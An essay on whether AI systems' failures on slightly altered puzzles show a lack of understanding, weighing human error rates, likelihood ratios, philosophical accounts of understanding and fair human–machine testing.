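# Human brittleness as the baseline for judging machine generalization failures

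## The argument from brittleness and the comparison it leaves out

Artificial intelligence systems that solve hard problems sometimes fail after a small change to a familiar one. Many researchers conclude from such failures that the systems do not understand the problems they solve. This argument from brittleness assumes that a person who understood the problem would have coped with the change. Experiments on human reasoning can test that assumption.

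A typical case is a puzzle about a row of 100 closed lockers. In the well-known version, one person opens every locker, a second closes every second locker, a third changes every third one (opening it if it is closed, closing it if it is open), and so on until 100 people have passed. Each locker changes once for every number that divides its position. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the ten lockers at positions 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 end up open. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, stopped the puzzle after the second person. That version needs no number theory, because the second person closes every other locker and leaves 50 open. Google's model Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

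Gemini is a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Predicting text can also be a way to solve puzzles. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solution as a string of symbols, sixteen for the starting board and then one for each tile moved, so a network that correctly predicts the next symbol after the starting board has found the next move.

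Brittleness is a marked loss of performance when a task changes in a way that should not make it harder. Robustness is steady performance under such changes. Failure on the shortened locker puzzle is an extreme case of brittleness, since the change made the task much easier. The usual explanation is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is tested on. Web pages that describe the locker puzzle nearly always continue to the hundredth person and give the answer 10. The shortened puzzle shares most of its wording with those pages but has a different answer.

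Newer models fail less often. Malek and colleagues altered 97 puzzles to make them trivial. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 79.4% on the originals to 17.5% on the altered versions, while the accuracy of o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, fell only from 87.6% to 74.2%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on elementary questions grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt but got a whole family right only 85.8% of the time on average. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception.

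### From failure to lack of understanding

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the brittleness of AI systems as among the "key indicators of their lack of understanding". That phrase refers to older systems, such as those for face recognition and machine translation, but the paper adds that large language models remain brittle too. One of its examples is BERT, an early language model that came close to human scores on a test of picking which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that single words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the questions to remove those cues, BERT did no better than guessing.

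In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces a similar argument to his 1998 work. He writes that neural networks can generalise within the range of data they learned from, but that their generalisations "tend to break down outside that distribution". *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis as collecting "telltale mistakes" that they think indicate a lack of understanding. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles in 149 ways and saw a "gap between linguistic fluency and logical understanding" in the results.

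Some sceptics reach the same conclusion without any appeal to failures. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, whom Mitchell and Krakauer quote, expect only "a shallow understanding" from any system that learns from language alone, however well it scores. Human error rates have no bearing on that view. They do bear on the argument from brittleness, which has this form:

1. Whoever understands a domain copes with irrelevant changes to the problems in it.
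2. This system does not cope with such changes.
3. So this system does not understand the domain.

A change is "irrelevant" here if it makes the problem no harder for anyone who understands it, even if it changes the right answer, as it does with the lockers.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is a claim about everyone who understands, and people are the only uncontroversial examples. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave 100 adults a set of riddles, some of which had been changed so that they no longer contained a trick. In one of these, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Monday, and the question is how he did it. (In the original he leaves on Friday, which is the name of his horse.) People had no time limit and still got about one in five of the trick-free questions wrong, though presumably most of them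 knew how to count days. If even one person who seems to understand a domain fails in this way, then either the premise must be rejected or weakened, or that person did not understand the domain.

If a defender of the argument accepts that the premise is false and drops it, the locker answer no longer supports any conclusion about understanding. The failure still matters to anyone who relies on the system, and Marcus's reply to the human comparison is largely about this kind of reliability. But dropping the premise altogether is an overreaction, because one counterexample refutes "whoever understands copes" without showing that coping and understanding are unrelated. Similarly, a doctor counts a normal temperature as evidence against flu even though some people with flu have no fever.

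Weakening the premise is more promising, and it can be done in two ways. The first is to add conditions, so that the premise says anyone who understands will cope when they are attentive and have time to think. The argument is still deductive, but it now requires the system to have failed under comparable conditions, which is easy to overlook. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine of their models with extended reasoning switched off, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that o3, which reasons in steps, solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, while GPT-4o, which does not, solved 29.5%. A critic who excuses people's failures when they are rushed should also excuse the failures of models run without step-by-step reasoning. The second way is to add "usually" to the premise, which makes the argument probabilistic.

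The remaining option is to deny that the people who failed understood. This is sometimes right. A student who has memorised "ten lockers" and gives that answer to the short version may never have understood the long one. But it is hard to believe that this explains every failure, since someone who looks for a trick in the cowboy question still knows the days of the week. Treating every failure as proof that understanding was absent also makes the premise true by definition, because no experiment could then find a person who understands and fails. Perhaps some account of understanding would justify so strict a definition, but many people would fail to meet it, along with the machines.

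### How much a failure weighs

The version with "usually" can be made exact. Write P(failure | understanding) for the probability that a system fails the test if it understands, and P(failure | no understanding) for the probability that it fails if it does not. The weight of a failure as evidence is the ratio of the two:

weight = P(failure | no understanding) ÷ P(failure | understanding)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test that the system lacks understanding equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

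In an invented example, a system fails a test. Beforehand, it seemed equally likely to have or lack understanding, so the odds were 1 to 1. A system without understanding would fail 90% of the time. If those who understand fail 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, the odds become 90 to 1, and the probability that the system lacks understanding is 90/91, or about 99%. If those who understand fail 30% of the time, the same failure gives a ratio of only 3 and a probability of 3/4.

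| How often those who understand fail | Weight of one failure | Probability of no understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |

Altered puzzles make good tests because they raise the top of the ratio. A system with no understanding may recall the right answer to an ordinary puzzle from its training text, but on an altered one, recall produces a wrong answer. The bottom of the ratio usually comes from data on people, and the literature often has little of this data. Malek and colleagues intend the answers to their trivial puzzles to be "immediately obvious by common sense", but the main text of their paper gives scores for ten models and none for people. They may well be right about most of the items. But whether people fail 1% or 20% of the time makes a large difference to the conclusion, and intuition is a poor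 guide to the actual rate.

In the riddle experiment, people answered 80.5% of the trick-free questions correctly, a measured failure rate of 19.5%. Compared with the invented 90%, this gives a ratio of about 4.6 and a probability of 82%. I would be wrong to apply that number to the lockers or any other test.

The participants came from Princeton University's volunteer pool, the riddles were all of one kind, and the calculation counts every participant as understanding. If some did not understand, the true failure rate among those who did is lower, and a machine's failure is stronger evidence that it does not understand.

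Tests that nobody can pass are at the far end of the scale. In 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the study behind Marcus's "knockout blow", in which reasoning models failed on increasingly long versions of several puzzles. One puzzle was to ferry pairs of passengers across a river in a boat that holds three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that this puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, and the Apple team had included larger numbers. Every solver fails those versions, with or without understanding, so the ratio is 1 and the failure is not evidence either way.

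The way testers choose their questions matters too. Malek and colleagues told their puzzle writers to check that large models still got each altered puzzle wrong and, if not, to try again. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model from a panel had failed it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes models look worse than a random draw of easy questions would. The effect is strongest for single striking examples. Suppose someone who understands slips on 1% of easy questions, at random. A tester who tries 100 questions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one slip. A system without understanding will almost certainly fail at least once as well. So a failure found somewhere among 100 questions has a weight of about 1.6, while a failure on one question chosen in advance would have a weight of 90.

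Multiplying the weights of several failures is legitimate only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely once it is settled whether the system understands. Three independent failures with a weight of 3 each would have a combined weight of 27. Starting from even odds, they would raise the probability that the system does not understand to 96%, compared with 75% after one failure. But suppose that a habit of answering from memory causes failure on every altered puzzle, and that no one without the habit fails. If 30% of those who understand have the habit, and 90% of those who do not understand have it, three failures have a weight of 0.90 ÷ 0.30, or 3, so the second and third add nothing to the first.

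Failures on altered puzzles do seem to share a cause of this sort. Malek and colleagues also altered the Linda problem, a famous question about whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Their version states that Linda is active in the movement, then asks whether it is more probable that she is active in it or that she is a bank teller. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose bank teller and explained the fallacy in the original question. When the researchers gave altered puzzles a new setting and new wording but kept their logic, every model tested did better, with o1 rising from 50% to 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. Fascendini and colleagues found that the more closely a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on a matching version without the trick. A long list of such failures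 is good evidence that memorised text interferes with reading, but much weaker evidence about understanding than its length suggests.

The errors that remain in the best recent models may be more scattered. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its errors fall at random, it should get four in a row right about 89% of the time, close to the 85.8% that Kelly and colleagues measured. Multiplying the weights of the failures is easier to defend when errors are scattered, but the calculation must then include the successes too. With the invented rates of 90% and 30%, a single success has a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or one seventh, which nearly cancels two failures.

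The reply "humans fail too" is therefore about the bottom of the ratio. If people who understand often fail a test, a machine's failure on it is weaker evidence that the machine doesn't understand than it seemed. In the example above, the probability of no understanding drops from 99% to 75%. The reply cannot show that the machine understands. Even 75% is higher than the starting probability of 50%, and the failure would count in the machine's favour only if those who understand failed more often than those who do not. A case for machine understanding needs successes that would be unlikely without it, and BERT's near-human score illustrates how hard those are to identify.

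The reply also does not address arguments that rest on something other than the rate of failure. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of the Apple study, told Marcus that the team had never based its argument on people having no limits. Mirzadeh pointed instead to the steps the models wrote out, and to an experiment in which giving the models the solution algorithm did not improve their performance. Answering that with human data would require giving people the same algorithm and seeing how well they followed it.

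## What "understanding" has to mean for the argument to work

The first premise of the argument from brittleness is that anyone who understands a domain copes with irrelevant changes to its problems. No one can check this premise without first defining "understanding", because under a stricter definition fewer people count as understanding the domain, and those people fail less often.

### Two systems that predict falling objects

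*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of understanding using two imaginary systems. Both receive a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for particular times. EQUATION calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. The formula ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than the table at the times the table covers. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

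The two systems fail on different questions. Suppose LOOK-UP's table covers a steel ball falling for each whole number of seconds from 1 to 10.

| Question | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| The ball falls for 2 seconds | Right | Very nearly right (19.6 m) |
| The ball falls for 2.5 seconds | No entry | Very nearly right (30.6 m) |
| The ball falls for 10 seconds | Right | Too far (490 m), because of air resistance |
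| The ball falls for 2 seconds on the Moon | Wrong | Wrong (19.6 m, when the true distance is about 3.2 m) |

Changing the time from 2 seconds to 2.5 makes the problem no harder for anyone who understands falling, so LOOK-UP is brittle in the way the argument describes, yet it scores higher than EQUATION. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about what follows. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode treats the score as only indirect evidence of understanding and prefers EQUATION, because it contains the relationship between time and distance.

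Dr Decode holds a model-based account, in which understanding is a matter of what a system has inside it, such as representations or algorithms. Dr Benchmark holds a simple version of an ability-based account, in which understanding is a matter of what a system can do. But ability-based accounts need not favour LOOK-UP. If the ability that matters is predicting the distance for new times as well as stored ones, EQUATION does better on both accounts.

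Some philosophers also require that the structure or ability came from contact with the thing understood. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it meets this requirement and might be said to understand those particular drops, though hardly gravity. The description of EQUATION doesn't specify how it was developed. Other philosophers require conscious experience, and the description of the two systems doesn't establish whether either has it.

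### Grasping how things depend on each other

The philosopher James Woodward connects explanation with questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that a generalisation explains an outcome only if it correctly predicts how the outcome would change under some interventions. A rough formula relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser explains a little, because it predicts the effect of adding more water.

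They contrast the ordinary law of falling, h = at², with a doctored one:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

The height of the drop is h, the time it takes is t, and a is a constant, 4.9 if the units are metres and seconds. The heights h₀, h₁ and so on are chosen in advance. At each of them one bracket equals zero, so the extra term vanishes and the law gives the right time. If the chosen heights are 4.9 and 19.6 metres, the doctored law correctly gives 1 and 2 seconds, but for a drop of 10 metres it makes t² negative, so there is no answer. Hitchcock and Woodward compare a law like this to a broken watch that is right twice a day, and they deny that it explains anything. LOOK-UP has much the same defect, since its right answers are isolated points.

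A person can also have a good explanation without grasping it. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm describes a child whose house has burned down. The fire chief tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the child might accept this and repeat it to friends without thinking about it further. Grimm thinks the child begins to understand when they see how the fire depended on the wiring, so that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Grimm regards this as a kind of ability, because someone who sees the dependence can answer Woodward's what-if questions.

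Alison Hills's account of understanding centres on abilities. A person needs what Hills calls "cognitive control", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains as being able to manipulate the relationship between a claim and the reasons for it, for example by drawing further inferences. In one of Hills's examples, a person accepts on good authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, but cannot answer when asked about fish or about animals reared in better conditions. Even if the claim and the reason are both true, this person does not understand why eating meat is wrong.

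Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, defines understanding something as having mental representations of it that one can manipulate in thought. This definition combines structure with ability, and a representation's practical effects determine whether it counts toward understanding.

All of these views make coping with some changes part of understanding. In their examples, the subject itself changes, such as the wiring or the animals. The shortened locker puzzle makes the same kind of change by asking what would have happened if only two people had walked past. Someone who cannot work that out can hardly understand the solution to the long version. But a person who gets the trick-free version of the cowboy riddle wrong because they expected a trick may still be able to answer any what-if question about days and journeys. Under the definitions of Hills, Grimm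 and Wilkenfeld, someone who understands could still have a lapse like that, so a critic who wants to treat it as a failure of understanding needs a further reason.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the abilities are special to understanding. Emily Sullivan, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, points out that ordinary knowledge seems to require them too. For example, someone who knows that a traffic light is red would also have got the colour right in similar circumstances. If she is right, failures after small changes cast doubt on a person's knowledge as well as their understanding, which makes a very strict reading of the first premise even harder to accept.

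### True by definition, or in need of evidence

If understanding a domain just means coping with irrelevant changes in it, the first premise is true by definition, and every human lapse counts against human understanding. The conclusion "this system does not understand" then means only "this system does not cope", which repeats the second premise. Critics of AI usually want to conclude something more, for example that the system's correct answers were hollow or that it will fail at related tasks. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how people draw such conclusions about one another. Someone who can explain a thing can probably also predict it and diagnose its faults, so failure at one of these is reasonable evidence against the others. Queloz and Beckmann consider this inference largely reliable for people but hazardous for language models,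 in which many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. These are claims about how people and models work, and no definition of understanding could establish them.

Ability-based accounts can be more lenient, because someone can have an ability and still make mistakes. A pianist who misses a note can still play the piece. On a lenient account, a single wrong answer would not show that a person or a machine lacks understanding. But such an account needs a pass mark, and the choice of pass mark determines who counts as understanding. The people in the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, who got about four in five trick-free questions right, would fail as a group if the pass mark were 95% but succeed if it were 75%. Any machine that scored 75% on the same questions under the same conditions would also succeed at the lower mark.

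On a model-based account, the first premise becomes the empirical claim that systems with the right internal structure perform robustly. This claim could be false, because a system might have the structure and fail to use it. A system might also perform very robustly without the structure. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a system built from look-up tables could imitate intelligence and still understand nothing.

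Testing the claim requires a way to identify the structure other than by performance. If researchers infer that a structure is missing because the system failed, they cannot use the same failure to show that systems without the structure fail. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a language model on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and then recovered the state of the board from the model's internal activity. In another case, a model trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Researchers found this by examining the model's outputs more closely. Chen and colleagues warn that methods for decoding internal representations work only under limited conditions and can be unreliable. Experiments are also needed to find out whether people who show understanding in other ways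 perform more robustly.

If understanding requires a particular history, its link to brittleness is weaker still. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. A second Alex is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but the system has never met her. It would behave identically towards both, so anyone who thinks it understands only the first Alex is relying on its history, and no pattern of failures could reveal the difference. Brittleness bears on history only where the wrong history also harms performance, as in model collapse, where models trained repeatedly on the output of other models deteriorate.

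Conscious experience raises a similar difficulty. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) ties understanding to an inner awareness that gives symbols their meaning, and argues that we can explain what AI systems do without assuming they have it. If awareness doesn't affect performance, systems with and without it fail equally often, so a failure is no evidence about whether a system is aware.

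John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment has the same consequence. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a book of instructions to send out suitable replies to messages in Chinese. Searle argues that the person understands none of the messages, and a better instruction book, with replies to any altered question, would not change that. Someone who shares Searle's view can appeal to brittleness only by adding the premise that conscious beings cope better with altered problems than unconscious systems do. The feeling of understanding would be a poor basis for that premise. According to research by the psychologist Frank Keil, people often believe they understand how the pedals drive a bicycle or how a helicopter takes off, and are often badly wrong.

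### How much understanding, and of what

Most philosophers think that understanding comes in degrees, although it has been treated here as all or nothing so far. In Grimm's example, a cook chopping onions who knows that the onions are making their eyes water understands something. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds in the onions understands more, and can predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. Grimm rejects the view that only the chemist understands. If understanding required knowing the chemistry, it would be hard to explain why it didn't also require knowing the physics, and people would lack much of the understanding they ordinarily credit themselves with.

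The same reasoning applies to the first premise. If understanding required coping with every irrelevant change, the cook would not count as understanding. A more plausible premise is that the better someone understands a domain, the more kinds of change they cope with. Failures would then help to measure how much a system understands, and the useful comparison would be with how much people understand by the same measure.

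But degrees of understanding are hard to put on a single scale. *Explicating objectual understanding* proposes three scales: how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it. LOOK-UP fits the facts better in the test and EQUATION is usable at more times, so neither is ahead on every scale. Hitchcock and Woodward make the related point that explanations can gain depth by losing accuracy.

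It also matters what the system is supposed to understand. EQUATION fails on the Moon because its value of g is fixed. Newton's law of gravitation, combined with his second law of motion, also works there because it includes the body's mass and radius as variables. If EQUATION understands anything, it understands falling near the Earth's surface, not gravity in general.

People's understanding has limits of this kind too. A student may correctly calculate how long a stone takes to fall from a tower, yet be baffled to hear that an orbiting space station is also falling, even though the same law governs both. The student half knows how to solve the problem when the station is described as a falling object, but calling it a satellite makes it seem to belong to a different subject. It would be pointless to argue about whether this student understands gravity, but the narrower question of whether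 they understand falling stones has a fairly clear answer.

The argument from brittleness should be equally specific. Gemini's wrong answer about the lockers is better evidence about its grasp of that puzzle than about its grasp of arithmetic. A narrow target makes the first premise easier to believe but also narrows the conclusion. Critics who conclude from one failed puzzle that "language models do not understand" have switched to a broader target.

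### Someone who knows the law and misapplies it

Chen and colleagues mention a person who often misapplies Newton's law of gravitation, even though research shows that the person's brain encodes the law. Under this law, the pull between two bodies is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between their centres. If a satellite moves from 400 to 800 kilometres above the ground, its distance from the Earth's centre grows from about 6,770 to 7,170 kilometres, so the pull weakens by about 11%. A student who uses the height above the ground as r thinks the distance has doubled and concludes that the pull has weakened by 75%.

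If understanding only requires the right internal structure, a student who has stored the law but often makes this mistake still understands it, and is a counterexample to the first premise. If understanding is an ability, the student lacks it and is not a counterexample. Chen and colleagues report that people might be reluctant to say such a person understands, and they treat this as a reason to require more than internal structure. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, offers a way to avoid choosing between these accounts by treating accuracy and ability as separate respects in which understanding can be good. The student's understanding is then good in accuracy but poor in ability.

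The cause of the mistake also matters. The student may never have learned that r runs from centre to centre, and so be missing part of the law. Or the student may know this but forget it when a question mentions height. The fault may then lie more in performance (what someone does on a particular test) than in competence (what they can do under ideal conditions).

Queloz and Beckmann propose a definition for AI systems that takes account of both possibilities. A system understands when it has sound internal procedures, it reliably uses the right ones, and they determine its answers. This definition probably serves the argument from brittleness better than the others above. It makes the first premise plausible but not trivial, since a system that reliably uses sound procedures will cope with most irrelevant changes, and it makes the conclusion about how the system works. But a wrong answer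 then has two possible explanations. Gemini may have had no procedure for the shortened locker puzzle, or it may have had one but given the memorised answer instead. Both would count as a lack of understanding on this definition, but they call for different remedies and give different reasons to expect failure elsewhere. A teacher can begin to tell which explanation applies to the student by asking which two points the distance in Newton's law is measured between.

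## Competence, performance and fair testing of people and machines

The student who puts the wrong distance into Newton's law may know the right one perfectly well. Linguists have worked with this gap between knowledge and use since the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A standard illustration is centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another:

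- The rat ate the malt.
- The rat the cat killed ate the malt.
- The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt.

Most people get lost in the last sentence, although it only repeats a step they managed in the second. Chomsky held that the sentence is grammatical and that readers get lost because they run out of short-term memory. Hardt (2025) explains in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* that a reader who gets to the third noun already has three unfinished clauses to keep in mind.

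*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that English grammar simply forbids double embedding. The difficulty of reading such sentences grows with each level of embedding, and it also depends on details such as whether the innermost noun is a pronoun. "The mouse that the cat that I chased bit died" is hard to read, but it is easier with "I" than with "the dog". A ban on double embedding would rule out both versions equally, whereas a memory limit can explain the difference.

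Other failures reveal missing knowledge. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned it has no hidden competence in the language. So the premise that anyone who understands a task can do it needs an exception for obstacles such as a memory limit, and that exception has to apply to machines too.

### Giving both sides the same chance

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should test machines the way psychologists test infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them puppet shows, babies stare longer at objects that float in mid-air than at objects that rest on a surface, and Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along.

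Fair testing can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees that live among people do not learn to speak, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar, so it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

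Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and, where neither will work, giving each a task that suits it. Doctored photographs illustrate the case for human limits. A change too small for people to see can make a neural network label a cat as a dog, but the comparison is unequal because people see the photograph through imperfect eyes, while the network receives every pixel exactly. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The changes that worked gave the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly took it for a dog as well.

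Networks also label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so "meaningless pattern" isn't an available answer. Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns with a few labels from the list, and people agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance. This shows some overlap between human and machine vision, though people could still have disagreed with the networks often.

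The third recommendation concerns the choice of test items. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch is below a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, so Ullman and colleagues inferred that people rely on discrete features in a way that networks do not. But the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too.

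Some differences between people and machines remain under fair testing. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The task had only two possible answers, so a restricted list of labels could not explain the failure, and Kim and colleagues also ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause. Firestone accepts that this difference is deep.

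Another of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Many networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because they go by texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture was no guide to the object, and these networks went by shape. Firestone takes this to show that the networks could have used shape all along. But new training changes a network, so the result shows that such networks can learn to use shape. It does not show that they could use it before the new training.

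### An inflated picture of people

Testing people and machines under equal conditions is not enough if the critic misjudges how well people do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated view of human ability. He was writing about whether apes have a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* traces the habit to two errors: people define a vague term such as "theory of mind" by the human level of ability, and they overestimate that level. Buckner's main target is the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who reserves the term for a general ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that people do not rely on this ability in most of their everyday social interactions.

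Overestimating human abilities also makes unfair tests look fair. Christophe Boesch reviewed experiments comparing apes with humans and found that the humans often had advantages. A child might sit on a parent's lap and deal with another human, while a chimpanzee faced a stranger of a different species through Plexiglas. Researchers who think human social reasoning works equally well everywhere are unlikely to notice these advantages. As a remedy, Buckner proposes David Hume's rule that if people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must fit both.

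Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, brings the same charge against critics of neural networks. Critics often complain that networks need enormous numbers of examples where a child needs one. Buckner replies that ten minutes with a new toy may give an infant tens of thousands of examples, because each change of viewpoint provides a new one and the brain replays experiences during sleep. The estimate is rough, and Buckner admits that it is hard to decide what should count as an example.

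The premise that anyone who understands a task will cope with it is open to this charge too, since it overrates people more than the riddle experiment did. But anyone who makes the charge needs data on people as much as the critic does. Most people can tell whether two shapes are the same, so a critic who says so is not exaggerating. On harder tasks, whether the critic is exaggerating will depend on which people the researchers test.

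### Obstacles for language models

Some linguists use Chomsky's distinction to dismiss language models altogether, arguing that they only capture patterns of usage. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) considers this premature because researchers can control what a model learns from and intervene on its internal workings, which lets them test hypotheses about competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) identify two biases that lead people to underrate language models.

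They call one of these biases auxiliary oversight. It means overlooking an auxiliary factor, something outside the ability being tested that lowers performance. Such factors include task demands, limits on computation during the test, and internal mechanisms that interfere with one another.

Tests of grammar illustrate task demands. A researcher can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or can compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct and an incorrect sentence. Asking is more demanding because the model has to judge grammar as well as use it. Hardt describes how Dentella and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family about centre-embedded sentences and got answers no better than chance. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of paired correct and incorrect sentences, and the models scored close to perfect on most kinds of grammar. Centre embedding was the exception,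 but people also did little better than chance on it.

Probabilities are also an imperfect measure, since they reflect how common a sentence is as well as whether it is grammatical. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang found that GPT-2 and Gemma 2 distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical centre embedding by probability, but did not reproduce the clear-cut judgments of native speakers.

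A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If a tester demands a one-word answer, the model may not be able to do enough computation to work through the steps the problem needs. Many people who cannot multiply 47 by 86 in their heads can do it on paper, and writing out intermediate steps helps a model in a similar way.

Interference occurs, for example, when a model gives a memorised answer instead of one it could have worked out. This probably happened with some of Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles, though rewording the puzzles removed only a minority of o1's failures.

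Millière and Rathkopf's other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports Oh and Linzen's suggestion that language models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text. People have limited memory. It would be chauvinism to deny that a model has mastered grammar merely because it can easily retrieve the start of the sentence.

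Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment with visual puzzles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The solver works out from examples the rule for changing coloured grids, then applies it to a new grid. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. For o3 and two other reasoning models, the figure was about 70%. Some of the models' other rules fitted the examples but missed the intended concept, and some did not fit the examples at all. Failing to fit the examples is a good reason to reject a rule, whoever proposes it, but marking down a rule that does fit, just because the designer had another in mind, comes close to chauvinism.

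### The dispute over nested grammar

Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", where one subject and its verb ("man" and "holds") are nested between another subject and its verb ("keys" and "are"). In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), they examined an older kind of network trained on Italian Wikipedia. A handful of its 1,300 units carried a subject's number, singular or plural, to a distant verb. Lakretz and colleagues reasoned that these units would hold the number of "keys" until "are" arrived, so the network would have no reliable way to carry the number of "man" to "holds".

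The network failed on the inner verb, as predicted. In an experiment with 61 Italian students and 540 sentences, the students also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 in English. The researchers checked whether each model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb of short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", but fell below chance when the researchers added three words, as in "near the cabinet".

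The models scored below chance on the inner verb in one arrangement, where a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". So they usually preferred the wrong verb there, presumably because the plural nouns favoured "hold". They stayed above chance on the outer verb.

The comparison was unequal because the people were Italian speakers who had received instructions, while GPT-2 received English sentences without instructions. Lappin recounts that Andrew Lampinen tried to give models the orientation people had received by placing two example sentences before each test sentence. He tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger version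 did better than people on almost all the nested sentences. Both improved with eight examples. Lampinen pointed out that two examples contained less information than the instructions people received.

Both versions of Chinchilla are much larger than GPT-2, whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, so size may account for some of the difference from the earlier result. The improvement from two examples to eight is clearer evidence that the examples help, because each model's size stays the same. Two sentences can hardly teach a model English grammar, so the models probably already had the relevant knowledge and the examples helped them use it.

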